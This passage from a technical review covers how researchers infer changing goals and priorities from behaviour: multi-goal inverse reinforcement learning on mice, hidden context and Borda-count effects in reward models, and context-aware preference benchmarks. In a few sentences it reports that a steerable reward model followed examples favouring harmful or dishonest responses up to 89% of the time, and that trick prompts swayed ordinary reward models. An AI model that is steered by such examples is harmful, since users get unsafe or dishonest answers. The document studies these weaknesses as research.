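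In a simulation on such a grid, water was more rewarding than home for about the first 25 steps, but home was more rewarding by the end. From 160 simulated runs, the learner accurately recovered both maps and the changing weights, apart from constants that don't affect behaviour. A model with three maps predicted behaviour as well as one with two, so predictive accuracy alone wasn't enough to determine the true number of goals. For the thirsty mice, the learner found a water map and a home map. It also found an "explore" map in one of the two groups.

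The weights depend on the time step and are the same for every run. Suppose one mouse abruptly heads home at step 20 and another at step 40. The best shared curve falls gradually between those times, which describes neither animal. So a smooth curve can mean either that each mouse gradually lost interest in water or that different mice lost interest at different times.

### Goals that switch

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that an animal has one goal at a time and switches suddenly between goals. The switches follow a Markov chain, in which the chance of moving to another goal depends only on the current one. A mouse seeking water might have a 5% chance of switching to rest at each step, regardless of how long it has been seeking water.

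The learning algorithm alternates between two tasks. First, it uses its current estimates of the rewards and switching rates to infer the probability of each goal at every step. These probabilities depend on what the mouse did before and after, so a step towards the entrance is stronger evidence of tiredness if the mouse keeps going that way. Next, the algorithm updates the switching rates from those probabilities. It also samples steps in proportion to them and uses the samples to solve an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning problem for each goal. It then repeats both tasks with the new rewards and switching rates.

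For each group of mice in the maze, a model with two goals best balanced fit and simplicity. The thirsty mice seemed to alternate between seeking water and returning to the entrance, goals the researchers labelled "thirsty" and "tired". The "thirsty" goal dominated at first, and mice that had turned back rarely resumed the search. The other group's goals looked like exploring and being tired.

The labels need some caution because the model of the thirsty mice has no goal for exploration. The study that collected the data found that the animals spent 90% of their time in the maze exploring. With only two goals available, the learner has to assign exploratory steps to one of them.

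In a second experiment, nine mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse was choosing well, the water moved to the other spout. The learner found three modes. In one, the mice stayed with a spout that had just given water and left one that hadn't, and they chose correctly 86% of the time. In another they reacted to errors at random (64%), and in the third they switched spouts regardless of the last outcome (56%). This last mode appeared mostly just after the water moved and lasted only a few trials. It was also more common when the mice had been doing well just before the move, so it was probably deliberate exploration.

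Zhu and colleagues conclude that goals probably change in steps, because their model predicted behaviour in the maze better than the smooth model did. That may be true, but the two models differ in other ways that could explain the result. Zhu and colleagues' method solves for the rewards differently, and it outperformed the smooth model in a simulated grid even when both models had only one goal. It also lets each run switch goals at its own time, while the smooth model uses one schedule for all runs. A smooth model with separate weights for each run would make the comparison fairer.

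Whether objectives switch or change smoothly may depend on the task. *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that allows both. Mice hunting crickets switched between a small set of objectives during a trial. In mice learning a maze with cues, the researchers tracked how rewards changed as learning progressed. Jha was also an author of the smooth model.

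### Goals that depend on history

In a Markov chain, the next goal doesn't depend on how the animal reached its current one. One remedy, used in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025), is to include past locations in each state along with the present one. Their model outperformed models without history, but the computation required grows quickly, since tracking two locations at a time in the maze turns 127 states into 16,129.

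Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a small recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary of everything so far from one step to the next. (The model's acronym is PRISM, but it has nothing to do with the dataset of AI conversations.) At each step, the network updates its summary and gives every possible goal a probability. The learner multiplies this by the probability of the observed action under that goal, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

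P(goal k at step i) = fₖ(i)πₖ(aᵢ given sᵢ) / Σⱼ fⱼ(i)πⱼ(aᵢ given sᵢ)

where fₖ(i) is the network's output for goal k. If the network gives "water" 0.7 and "home" 0.3, but the mouse's move has a probability of 0.1 under "water" and 0.8 under "home", the probability of "home" rises to 0.24 / (0.07 + 0.24), or 77%. The learner then trains the network to match these probabilities, solves for each goal's rewards with the steps weighted by them, and starts again.

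The researchers first tried this on a simulated agent that gets frustrated. Each time it hits a barrier, a hidden counter goes up by one, and the agent's chance of switching goals is 15% times the counter, up to 90%. The network's estimates followed the growing frustration, but the recovered rewards were only slightly better than those from the Markov model, even though the simulation was built to require memory. On an error measure where 0 is perfect, the recurrent model scored 2.40 for the goal of reaching the destination and 5.60 for the goal of giving up, compared with 2.51 and 6.12 for the Markov model. A method that assumed a single fixed goal did even better on the first (2.06) but worse on the second (6.74).

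The three goals the recurrent model learned in the maze experiment were seeking water, going home and exploring. The model scored −0.65 on new runs, compared with −0.73 for the method of Ke and colleagues, where closer to zero is better. This comparison may be unfair because the network's input at each step includes the action the mouse took at that step. If the score uses the resulting goal probabilities, the prediction is partly based on the action being predicted. That would inflate the model's score, and more so with more goals. A fair test of prediction would give the network only earlier actions.

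The only human data in this line of work come from people operating a robot arm by remote control. Sheng and colleagues sorted the camera images into 2,048 states and the arm's movements into 32 actions. With four goals, the learner consistently divided the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and making minor adjustments, across different objects and settings. The score kept improving up to six goals, the most they tried, but the researchers chose four because further goals had no recognisable meaning.

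This shows that the method can find structure in human behaviour without labels, but it is poor evidence that people's priorities were changing. Someone who grasps a cup and then carries it to a shelf wanted the cup on the shelf all along. A single reward could explain the whole sequence if the state included whether the gripper was holding the cup.

### Fatigue, satiation and deadlines

Whether a model can represent a particular cause of shifting priorities depends on what its weights can respond to:

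| Model | Fatigue | Satiation | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights based on recorded context | Yes, given a measure such as hours awake | Yes, given the time since the last meal | Yes, given the time left |
| Smoothly changing weights | Yes, if it builds up on the same schedule in every run | Only if every run follows the same schedule | Yes, if it always comes at the same step |
| Markov switching | As a state that can begin at any time, with no build-up | As a state, with no link to the amount consumed | No, unless the time left is part of the state |
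| Recurrent network | Yes, if the inputs reflect past effort | Yes, if the inputs show what the agent has consumed | Yes, if it is always the same or the time left is an input |

The Markov model's limitation matters more for predicting behavior than for describing past behavior. One of Zhu and colleagues' simulated agents had a 50% chance of giving up at the eighth step if it was still on its way. A Markov chain can't express that rule, but the learner's average estimate of when agents had given up matched the truth, because their later movements showed that they had. An assistant that has to act before the user changes course doesn't have those later movements. The recurrent model, as published, isn't designed for live use either, since it works on complete recordings.

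A model that can represent satiation also can't necessarily detect it. The water port in the maze gave water at most once every 90 seconds. A mouse that drank and then left may have had enough, or it may have been just as thirsty and learned that waiting there was pointless. A learner that doesn't model the refill time will find a switch away from water in both cases. The same problem came up with people who abandoned the longer queue in the scheduling game, perhaps because they no longer expected to finish it.

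Deadlines would be easier to test because researchers can set them. None of these experiments varied a deadline for people, but the farming game described earlier did. Researchers could fit a recurrent model to its players' decisions, with the weeks left for each crop as one of the inputs, to test whether the model can learn how people's priorities change as time runs out.

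## Reward models that must work out an unstated context

The models in the previous section had the context as an input or could try to infer it from a sequence of choices. Most reward models have neither the context nor such a sequence, because their training data consist of a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the model's input, such as who the annotator was, the day of the week, a passing mistake or the instructions the annotator was following.

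Their example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students. Their feedback therefore trains the chatbot to leave the grant out. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but it means some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

Suppose reply A leaves out the grant and reply B explains it. In 60% of comparisons the student has a high income and A is better by 3 units of utility. In the other 40%, B is better by 6. B's expected utility is therefore higher by 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.6.

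Under the Bradley-Terry rule with β at 1, high-income students pick A 95.3% of the time and low-income students pick it 0.2% of the time. Overall, A wins 0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.002, or about 57% of comparisons. A reward model given only the replies fits this figure by scoring A about 0.29 above B, so it ranks the wrong reply higher.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because 57% is the correct figure. Each comparison shows which reply won but not by how much, so A would still win 57% of the time even if the low-income students needed the grant information ten times as badly.

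### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with enough data and every pair compared equally often, a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is its average chance of beating the others, named after a voting system that gives candidates points for each rival they outrank. Fitting adjusts the scores until each option's predicted average win rate matches the observed one, apart from a small correction that keeps scores from growing too large. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking options by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

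A third reply can change the order of the first two because the average covers every option in the data. Suppose reply C is 3 units worse than B for everyone. High-income students then prefer A to C by 6 units, while low-income students prefer C to A by 3.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | | 57% | 62% | 60% |
| Reply B | 43% | | 95% | 69% |
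| Reply C | 38% | 5% | | 21% |

The fitted model now puts B first, although no student has changed their mind about A or B. The result looks like a decoy effect, but it comes from the fitting, not from anyone's choices.

The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. A high-income student who wants A to come first could vote for C over B, despite preferring B, to lower B's average.

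Hidden context doesn't always cause problems. If it adds the same kind of random variation to every option, the Borda count and expected utility generally produce the same ranking. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the expected-utility ranking from comparisons that omit the context. Expected utility isn't always a safe target either, because it can give a small group with extreme preferences a lot of influence.

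### Splitting the error in two

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, propose making the context explicit. In their account, how useful a response is depends on the person's intent, which the prompt only partly reveals. Someone who asks why the sky is blue may want a scientific answer or one suited to a five-year-old.

Let p(z) be the probability of context z given the prompt, and Δ_z the true gap in utility between two responses in that context. The overall gap is the average, Δ = Σ p(z)Δ_z. A reward model that works the same way has its own estimates of both quantities, written with hats, and predicts Δ̂ = Σ p̂(z)Δ̂_z. Its error is

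Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p(z)Δ_z − Σ p̂(z)Δ̂_z

Now subtract and add Σ p(z)Δ̂_z, which is what the model would predict if it kept its own gaps but had the right probabilities. Regrouping gives

Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p(z)(Δ_z − Δ̂_z) + Σ (p(z) − p̂(z))Δ̂_z

The size of a sum is never greater than the sum of the sizes, so

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z)|Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |p(z) − p̂(z)| |Δ̂_z|

The first part is the error in judging responses once the context is known. The second is the error in guessing the context.

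Suppose a model estimates the gaps in the grant example as 2.5 and −5, instead of 3 and −6, and puts the chance of a high income at 70% instead of 60%. It predicts that A leads by 0.25 when B actually leads by 0.6, an error of 0.85. The two parts of the bound, 0.70 and 0.75, add up to 1.45. With the right probabilities, the model would have put B ahead by 0.5, so the wrong guess about income caused the wrong choice.

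How finely to divide the contexts is a matter of judgement. With no contexts at all, the second part is zero and the first accounts for all the error. A context as specific as "the preferred response is B" makes judging trivial, but guessing that context is as hard as answering the original question. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes. The bound doesn't prove that splitting the problem makes it easier, which depends on whether models can judge well when told the context.

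### Preferences that reverse with the context

Pitis and colleagues built the reasonable preference reversal datasets, with more than 20,000 examples. Each prompt comes with two responses and two contexts, and switching the context reverses which response is better. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class needs the response with nutritional facts and history, while a student in a business competition needs the one about economic impact. A model that ignores the context can only score about 50%.

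The context is either a one-sentence criterion or a longer scenario that only implies what matters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples, and people agreed with its labels at least 95% of the time in a check of 100 examples of each type. The table gives the share of correct choices, with a separate dataset by other researchers in the last column:

| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario | Separate dataset, with context |
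|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| The same Mistral model, trained on reversals | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |

The scores above 95% come from test examples made the same way as the training examples. The rise from 67.9% to 78.7% on the separate dataset is better evidence that the training taught the model a general ability to use context.

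Models could still fail to follow a context that conflicted with how they usually rated responses. On pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the trained Mistral model agreed with the original human preference 77% of the time without added instructions. When instructed to rate poor responses higher, it still agreed 52% of the time, though following the instruction fully would have lowered agreement to about 23%.

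Inferring an unstated context was harder than using a stated one. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote a plausible context for each Chatbot Arena pair from the prompt and responses, the trained model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy reached 90.9% when GPT-4 Turbo could also see which response had won, but a context written with that knowledge may give away the answer.

A context that stays the same across many questions is easier to infer. GPT-4 Turbo relabelled the test examples as five invented users would have judged them, then wrote a profile of each user from some of their choices. Average accuracy was 52.8% without a profile, 63.7% with a profile based on two choices, 69.6% with eight and 76.2% with 32. It was 80.3% with the true profiles, so the profiles based on 32 choices gave about 85% of the improvement that the true profiles did. Real people's priorities are harder to learn,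 as the attempts to recover individual weights from PRISM showed, and these invented users' priorities never changed.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Those scores are from 2024, and later tests made the context harder to use or find. The benchmark in *RewardAnything* (2025) gives reward models a written principle, which can rank several criteria by priority, and measures how well they apply it to new responses.

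*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find the relevant context in a history of eight conversations. In one case, a researcher wants to emphasise classical methods when writing with Dr. Chen and computational ones when writing with Dr. Park. The new request names the collaborator but doesn't repeat the preference. The best of ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found 65% of what the user wanted, and only 49% of what it inferred was correct. When it was given only the conversations that shared the current context, it found 85% of what the user wanted, and 70% of what it inferred was correct.

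Kim and colleagues also examined 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers, and 86% relied on a preference from the wrong context. When the researchers told the model what the user wanted, its responses scored 9.7 out of 10, up from 7.7. In terms of the bound, most of the error came from guessing the context. Language models generated the users and conversations, and people checked them, but real histories would probably be messier.

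Reward models have similar trouble with a user's history. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, paired responses that met a particular user's requirements with responses written to avoid them. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject, without any information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute this accuracy to overlap between personal requirements and general quality. Their human raters found the responses that avoided the requirements less helpful (about 4.4 out of 5, versus 4.9 for the others), so some of the accuracy may not reflect personal fit.

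In their tests, adding the user's past questions made reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded the original level, when another model first turned those questions into a list of likely requirements. This supports working out the context as a separate step.

A system can also apply a known preference in the wrong context. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, gave models a user's stored profile and asked them to write to people such as tax officials and loan officers. A user might like bold type and jokes, but only the bold type suits such a letter. GPT-5.2 applied 87% of the suitable preferences and 41% of the unsuitable ones. Gemini 3 Pro applied 89% and 86%, so it hardly distinguished between suitable and unsuitable preferences.

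Instructing the models to leave out unsuitable preferences cut misuse to 22% for GPT-5.2 and 13% for Gemini 3 Pro, while suitable use fell by less than four percentage points. The models could evidently tell suitable preferences from unsuitable ones much of the time but didn't do so by default. The benchmark covers only cases with a clear answer, and many real cases will be less clear.

A reward model can also infer the standard from examples. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) trained a model that reads between 1 and 64 sample comparisons before judging a new pair of responses. It outputs the probability that the first response is better and a measure of how much evidence supports that probability. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly investigates inferring a new person's reward function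 from a few comparisons.

Hong and colleagues' model was right 60.5% of the time on a general benchmark when given one example and 70.8% when given 64. An ordinary reward model scored 70.2% with no examples, so the advantage of Hong's model is flexibility rather than accuracy. When the examples favoured harmful or dishonest responses, the model followed them up to 89% of the time, which shows that it can adapt and that bad examples can misdirect it.

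### Language models' own shifting preferences

Developers increasingly use language models as annotators, judges and simulated users. If a model's preferences depend on the task in which a question appears, its labels also depend on unstated context.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (*LLMs Contain Multitudes*, 2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, which answered the same questions directly or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Some questions compared 15 countries on matters such as which had the more interesting culture. The researchers compared every pair of contexts for each model and type of question, and found a significant difference in 37% of the tests. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context also made a significant difference in 37% of tests, while rewording the question did so in 10% and changing the randomness of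 the output in 5%, the rate expected by chance.

Other questions compared 50 outcomes, from receiving a dollar to nuclear war. The overall ranking barely changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the exchange rates between outcomes changed more. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest. Comparing the extremes of five estimates exaggerates the effect of noise, and between two contexts the rates typically differed by a factor of 1.55. Some shifts affected important judgements. In a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in a given region for six of seven world regions, but it did so for none in the direct questions.

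When a model writes a Reddit post, it may be predicting what a Reddit user would argue, or its preferences may have changed, and Trhlik and colleagues don't try to separate the two. The distinction matters less to someone collecting labels, because the labels change either way. Leaving out the task doesn't solve the problem, since the direct questions produced some of the most unusual rankings.

### Sensitivity without agreement

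A system that gives longer answers to people on railway platforms is sensitive to context, even if those people want shorter ones. To be useful, it has to change its responses in the same direction as people's preferences change, and by a similar amount.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) compared 22 language models with 132 people on dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. Each dilemma was varied by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly or replacing strangers with family. All three changes made people, and nearly all the models, more willing to break the rule. But people shifted most when family was involved (12.2 percentage points) and least when the benefits were spelled out (8.3), whereas spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on most models.

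How often a model agreed with people on the original dilemmas also did not reliably predict how well its shifts matched theirs. GPT-4o Mini matched people on 65% of the originals and OpenHermes, an older open model, on 35%, but OpenHermes's shifts tracked people's more closely for two of the three changes. The human comparison used just 20 dilemmas, so a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance, and most of the correlations reported for individual models were lower.

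A model's choices can shift in the same way as people's even if its weights differ from theirs. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports 140,000 product choices by 12 models, with cues that lead people to focus on either quality or price. The cues substantially changed what all the models chose, but sensitivity to quality and price changed as predicted in only a quarter of the combinations of model and cue. A cue can make a model favour the expensive product by adding a constant to that product's utility, without changing wₖ(c). Such a model might match people's choices at the prices tested but not at other prices.

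### Asking, inferring and allowing for doubt

The grant example gives a rough estimate of the value of knowing the context. Without knowing a student's income, the chatbot does best by always giving reply B. If it asked and got a truthful answer, it could give A to the 60% who prefer it and gain 3 units each time, or 1.8 per student on average. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the student's lost time and annoyance amount to less than 1.8 units.

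The chatbot can infer the student's income instead of asking, but it will sometimes be wrong. If the guess is right 90% of the time for both groups, the chatbot gains 0.54 × 3 = 1.62 from the students it correctly gives A and loses 0.04 × 6 = 0.24 from those it wrongly gives A, for a net gain of 1.38 over always giving B. Below about 57% accuracy, always giving B is better.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) recommends clarifying questions, among other methods. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that models can generally uncover a user's preferences through conversation, though their success varied widely with the task. The users were simulated by GPT-4o, which doesn't get tired of questions as people do. Real people's answers will also depend on how the assistant asks the question, as the experiments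 on choosing and matching showed.

The third remedy detects that context is missing but doesn't identify it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a distribution of utilities for each response, so that a wide spread would indicate that something unrecorded affected the judgements. They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. For one version of the method, the responses explained 89% of the variation in utility when the model learned from the helpfulness labels alone, and 77% when it learned from the harmlessness labels alone. The figure fell to 53% when the researchers mixed the two without recording which was which, so the method had detected the missing context.

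They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful response for 25% of the prompts. One distributional model did worse, at 32%, when it compared responses by average utility. When it instead scored each response by a value near the bottom of the response's utility distribution, the figure fell to 13%, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only two percentage points lower than the ordinary model's. The improvement thus came from penalizing responses that some annotators would have rated very badly.

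That caution makes sense when a response is dangerous in one of the possible contexts. It works less well for the reader who wants a thorough answer at home and a brief one on the platform, because it would tend to favour a medium-length answer that is tolerable in both places but not ideal in either. For that reader, a wide spread is more useful as a signal to look for the context or ask how much time they have.

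## What choices can and cannot reveal about a shift in priorities

Suppose a system records where the reader is and finds that they choose thorough answers when they have time and brief ones on a railway platform. The record shows when the choices change, but not what changed in the reader. They may care less about thoroughness on the platform, or they may care just as much but get less out of a long answer when they might have to stop halfway through.

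In a linear model, both explanations predict exactly the same choices. If the context multiplies the weight on attribute k by a factor sₖ(c), then

[wₖ × sₖ(c)] × xₖ = wₖ × [sₖ(c) × xₖ]

The left side is a changed weight on the original feature, and the right side is the original weight on a rescaled feature. In the running example, the weights on thoroughness and brevity go from 0.7 and 0.3 at leisure to 0.4 and 0.6 on the platform. We could instead keep the leisure weights, multiply every thoroughness score by 4/7 and double every brevity score:

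| | Rescaled thoroughness | Rescaled brevity | Utility with weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough answer | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| Brief answer | 0.23 | 1.8 | 0.70 |

These are the same utilities that the changed weights gave. Choices between other answers wouldn't help, because the equation holds for any scores.

The difference matters once a system acts on what it has learned. If the reader still wants detail but can't take in a long text on the platform, an audio version might suit them. If they don't want detail there, they won't want the audio version either.

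In *Learning human preferences*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) gives the example of someone who likes to eat when hungry, which could be a preference for eating that depends on hunger or a constant preference for eating-when-hungry. The ambiguity is worse when a learner has to discover the features as well as the weights. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* notes that the same rewards can then be split into features and weights in infinitely many ways. The researchers had to align their learned features with the true ones before comparing them, which they could do only because they had built the simulation.

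The equivalence holds only for rescaling. If every answer above 100 words were equally useless on the platform, no single new weight could reproduce that pattern, and choices among answers of many lengths would reveal it.

### Noise that looks like indifference

In the Bradley-Terry rule, the consistency factor β multiplies every weight, so choices reveal only the product of β and each weight. At leisure, with β at 10, the reader picks the thorough answer 80% of the time. That rate drops to 67% if β falls to 5, perhaps because the reader is tired, or if β stays at 10 and both weights halve. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 doesn't separate these two causes, because any change in the weights' overall size then appears in the model as a change in β.

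The ratio between the weights is easier to recover. Extra noise of this kind moves choices towards 50% but never past it, so it could explain a fall from 80% to 60% but not why the reader's preference reverses on the platform.

### Features that change with the context

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, keep the weights fixed and let the context change the features. In their example, a robot helping in a kitchen can pass straight over the stove when it is off, but should keep further away the hotter it gets. A conventional learner might treat each temperature as a new task with its own reward. *Context Matters* argues that the person prefers safety to efficiency throughout, and that heat only changes how much the distance to the stove matters for safety.

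A calibrated feature takes the original feature, such as distance from the stove, and the full state of the kitchen, and returns a new value between 0 and 1. The reward is a weighted sum of these new values. With the stove off, the calibrated feature should have the same value at 2 steps as at 10, so that distance stops affecting the reward even though its weight hasn't changed. A small neural network for each feature has to learn which parts of the state matter.

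To train these networks, the robot asks a person contextual feature queries. The person judges in which of two states the robot better respects one feature, instead of choosing the state they prefer, as they would in an ordinary query. For distance from a laptop, they might pick a state with an empty mug over one with a full mug close to the laptop. They can also call the two states equal, as they would for distance from a stove when the stove is off.

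The learner predicts the answers with the Bradley-Terry rule, using the calibrated feature in place of utility. If P is the predicted probability of the state the person picked, or of either state in a tie, training minimises

loss = (1/n) × [Σ over picks (−log P) + λ × Σ over ties (−½ log P − ½ log(1 − P))]

where n is the number of answers. The first sum raises the value of the picked state relative to the other. The second is smallest when P is ½, which requires the two states to have equal values, so it flattens the feature where context makes it irrelevant. The researchers set λ to 10, so a tie counts ten times as much as a pick. Once the features are ready, the learner fits their weights to ordinary preference queries.

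In simulations, a robot arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil across a table. The context was the stove's heat, along with the block's weight, the cup's fullness or the utensil's sharpness. The comparison methods learned a shared representation from up to 50 different preferences. Calibrated features needed a tenth as many preference queries to learn a new preference as accurately, and were up to 15% more accurate after 5 to 10 queries. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features in a task instead of one. The tenfold reduction doesn't count the first stage, in which every method used 100 queries, or 300 when all three features varied. The method is therefore most useful when a robot has to learn several preferences in similar surroundings.

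The simulated learner's features sometimes failed to become flat when the stove was off or the cup was empty, the kind of situation that motivates the method. The researchers attribute this to random queries that covered those situations poorly.

Twelve people taught a system how far a robot carrying a utensil should stay from a person and from a stove. They answered 100 queries about each of these two features and rated four unlabelled versions of each feature: the original and versions trained on 25, 50 and 100 of their answers. They rated every trained version above the original, and the ratings levelled off after 50 answers. Six people had much the same idea of how the utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and the other six described five variations on that idea.

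This work assumes that preferences are fixed and does not test that assumption. The simulated users scored states with fixed weights on calibrated features, so the simulations show how well the method works when the assumption is true. In the study with people, participants judged features one at a time, and nobody estimated their weights in different contexts. A direct test would fit the weights separately for hot and cold stoves and check whether they match. Even then, a person who is asked whether a robot stays far enough from a cold stove may say yes because they don't care about that distance. Their answer about the feature would then already include its weight.

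The assumption is least plausible when the context affects the person rather than the kitchen. For example, a cook in a hurry may care less about safety in general. The method could represent this by flattening the features for the stove, the laptop and nearby people, but it would need to learn three changes when only one had occurred. If all the features that serve one value flatten at once, a change in that value's weight is probably the better explanation.

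### Rules for editing each feature

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, also let features change before a person compares options. In the first stage of their model, the person edits each feature. They might ignore it, treat the number of dependants as "none" or "any", or count each extra year of life for less than the last. In the second stage, they combine the edited features. For patients A and B,

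P(A over B) = σ(Σ hₖ(Aₖ) − Σ hₖ(Bₖ))

where hₖ is the editing rule for feature k and σ is the logistic function. If hₖ simply multiplies the feature by a constant, this is ordinary logistic regression, and the constant is the weight. In general, hₖ combines the edited feature and its weight in a single curve, so the model doesn't try to separate them.

Cousins and colleagues derive this form from a few axioms. For instance, the order in which the options appear must not matter, and the chance of choosing A over C must follow from the chances of choosing A over B and B over C. A rule can also depend on another feature. For example, years of life gained might count only for patients without dependants. Here the condition is a feature of the patient, but the same mathematics would work for a condition such as time pressure.

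The researchers fitted the model to each person's choices about who should get a kidney, and tested it on choices they had held back. They also tested it on simulated people who followed rules of thumb. The average accuracies, for the version that predicts probabilities, were:

| Model | Study of 15 people | Study of 40 people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
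| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Additive model with smooth curves | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the two-stage model was at most one percentage point better than logistic regression, which has no editing rules. But the two-stage model gives a more detailed account of how someone may have decided. In its model of one participant's choices, the difference between no dependants and one was large, the difference between one and two was small, and years of life gained mattered only for patients with no dependants. It predicted 78% of that person's choices correctly, compared with 76% for logistic regression.

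We can't tell from a two-point difference whether the participant thought this way. The researchers wrote the rules for the simulated people, and the model recovered thresholds such as extra credit for waiting more than six years. That is good evidence that it can find editing rules when they exist. The best evidence that real people use such rules comes from interviews that Cousins and colleagues cite, in which participants described treating the number of dependants as "none" or "any".

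### Goals and mistakes

So far, we have assumed that people act on their priorities, apart from random noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. The result is a policy π, meaning what the person does in every situation:

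p(R) = π

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. So even someone who knew what a person would do in every situation couldn't deduce from that alone what the person wants.

The reader on the platform could therefore want brief answers there and choose sensibly. They could want thorough answers everywhere but choose badly under time pressure. Or they could want brief answers everywhere but overestimate how much they will read on a quiet evening. All three explanations fit the same choices, but an assistant would have to treat the reader differently under each.

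The usual ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder because the learner knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, a 2026 text on the foundations of the field, shows what remains uncertain in that case. We can add a bonus Φ for arriving in a state and take it back when the agent leaves:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected Φ of the next state) − Φ(s)

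where γ is the discount factor. The agent behaves the same way under r and r′, whatever the bonuses are. *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) describes a remedy, which is to observe the same agent in two environments that work differently. Under suitable conditions, two are enough. But the agent's reward has to be the same in both, and whether it stays the same is exactly what we want to know about someone whose priorities may shift with their surroundings.

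Priorities are even harder to infer from choices between rewards at different times. Many people would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, but some of them would also choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow. This reversal is inconsistent with the exponential discounting that standard models assume. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that the behaviour of people who discount this way doesn't give a learner enough information to work out the best policy for them.

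### Is the simplest explanation enough?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, as scientists do, doesn't solve the problem the theorem raises. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the planner and the reward.

Suppose the shortest description of everything a person would do takes a million bits. Any planner and reward that produce this behaviour must together take at least about a million bits too, because otherwise adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward would give a shorter description of the behaviour. One possible explanation is that the person wants nothing and acts purely from habit. This takes only a few bits more than the behaviour itself, so it is among the simplest explanations possible. It is about as simple to say that the person always wants to do exactly what they do, or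 that they hate everything they do and always pick the worst option.

Reversing an explanation also adds almost no complexity, since it takes only two extra minus signs, one on what the person wants and one in the planner. If a person wants R and pursues it with some biases, someone who wants the opposite of R and whose planner reverses everything it receives would behave the same way.

Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is, for example how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate. People's judgements about these vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of questions, and nobody has found a simple procedure for making them.

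This last step is the weakest, and the researchers present it as a conjecture. If people really pursue goals in biased ways, a very complicated explanation can still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. A physical theory, for example, also covers what would have happened in other circumstances, so it contains more information than a list of observations, yet it may be shorter to write down. But this objection doesn't help rule out the reversed explanation, which is about as short as the sensible one, whatever the sensible one turns out to be.

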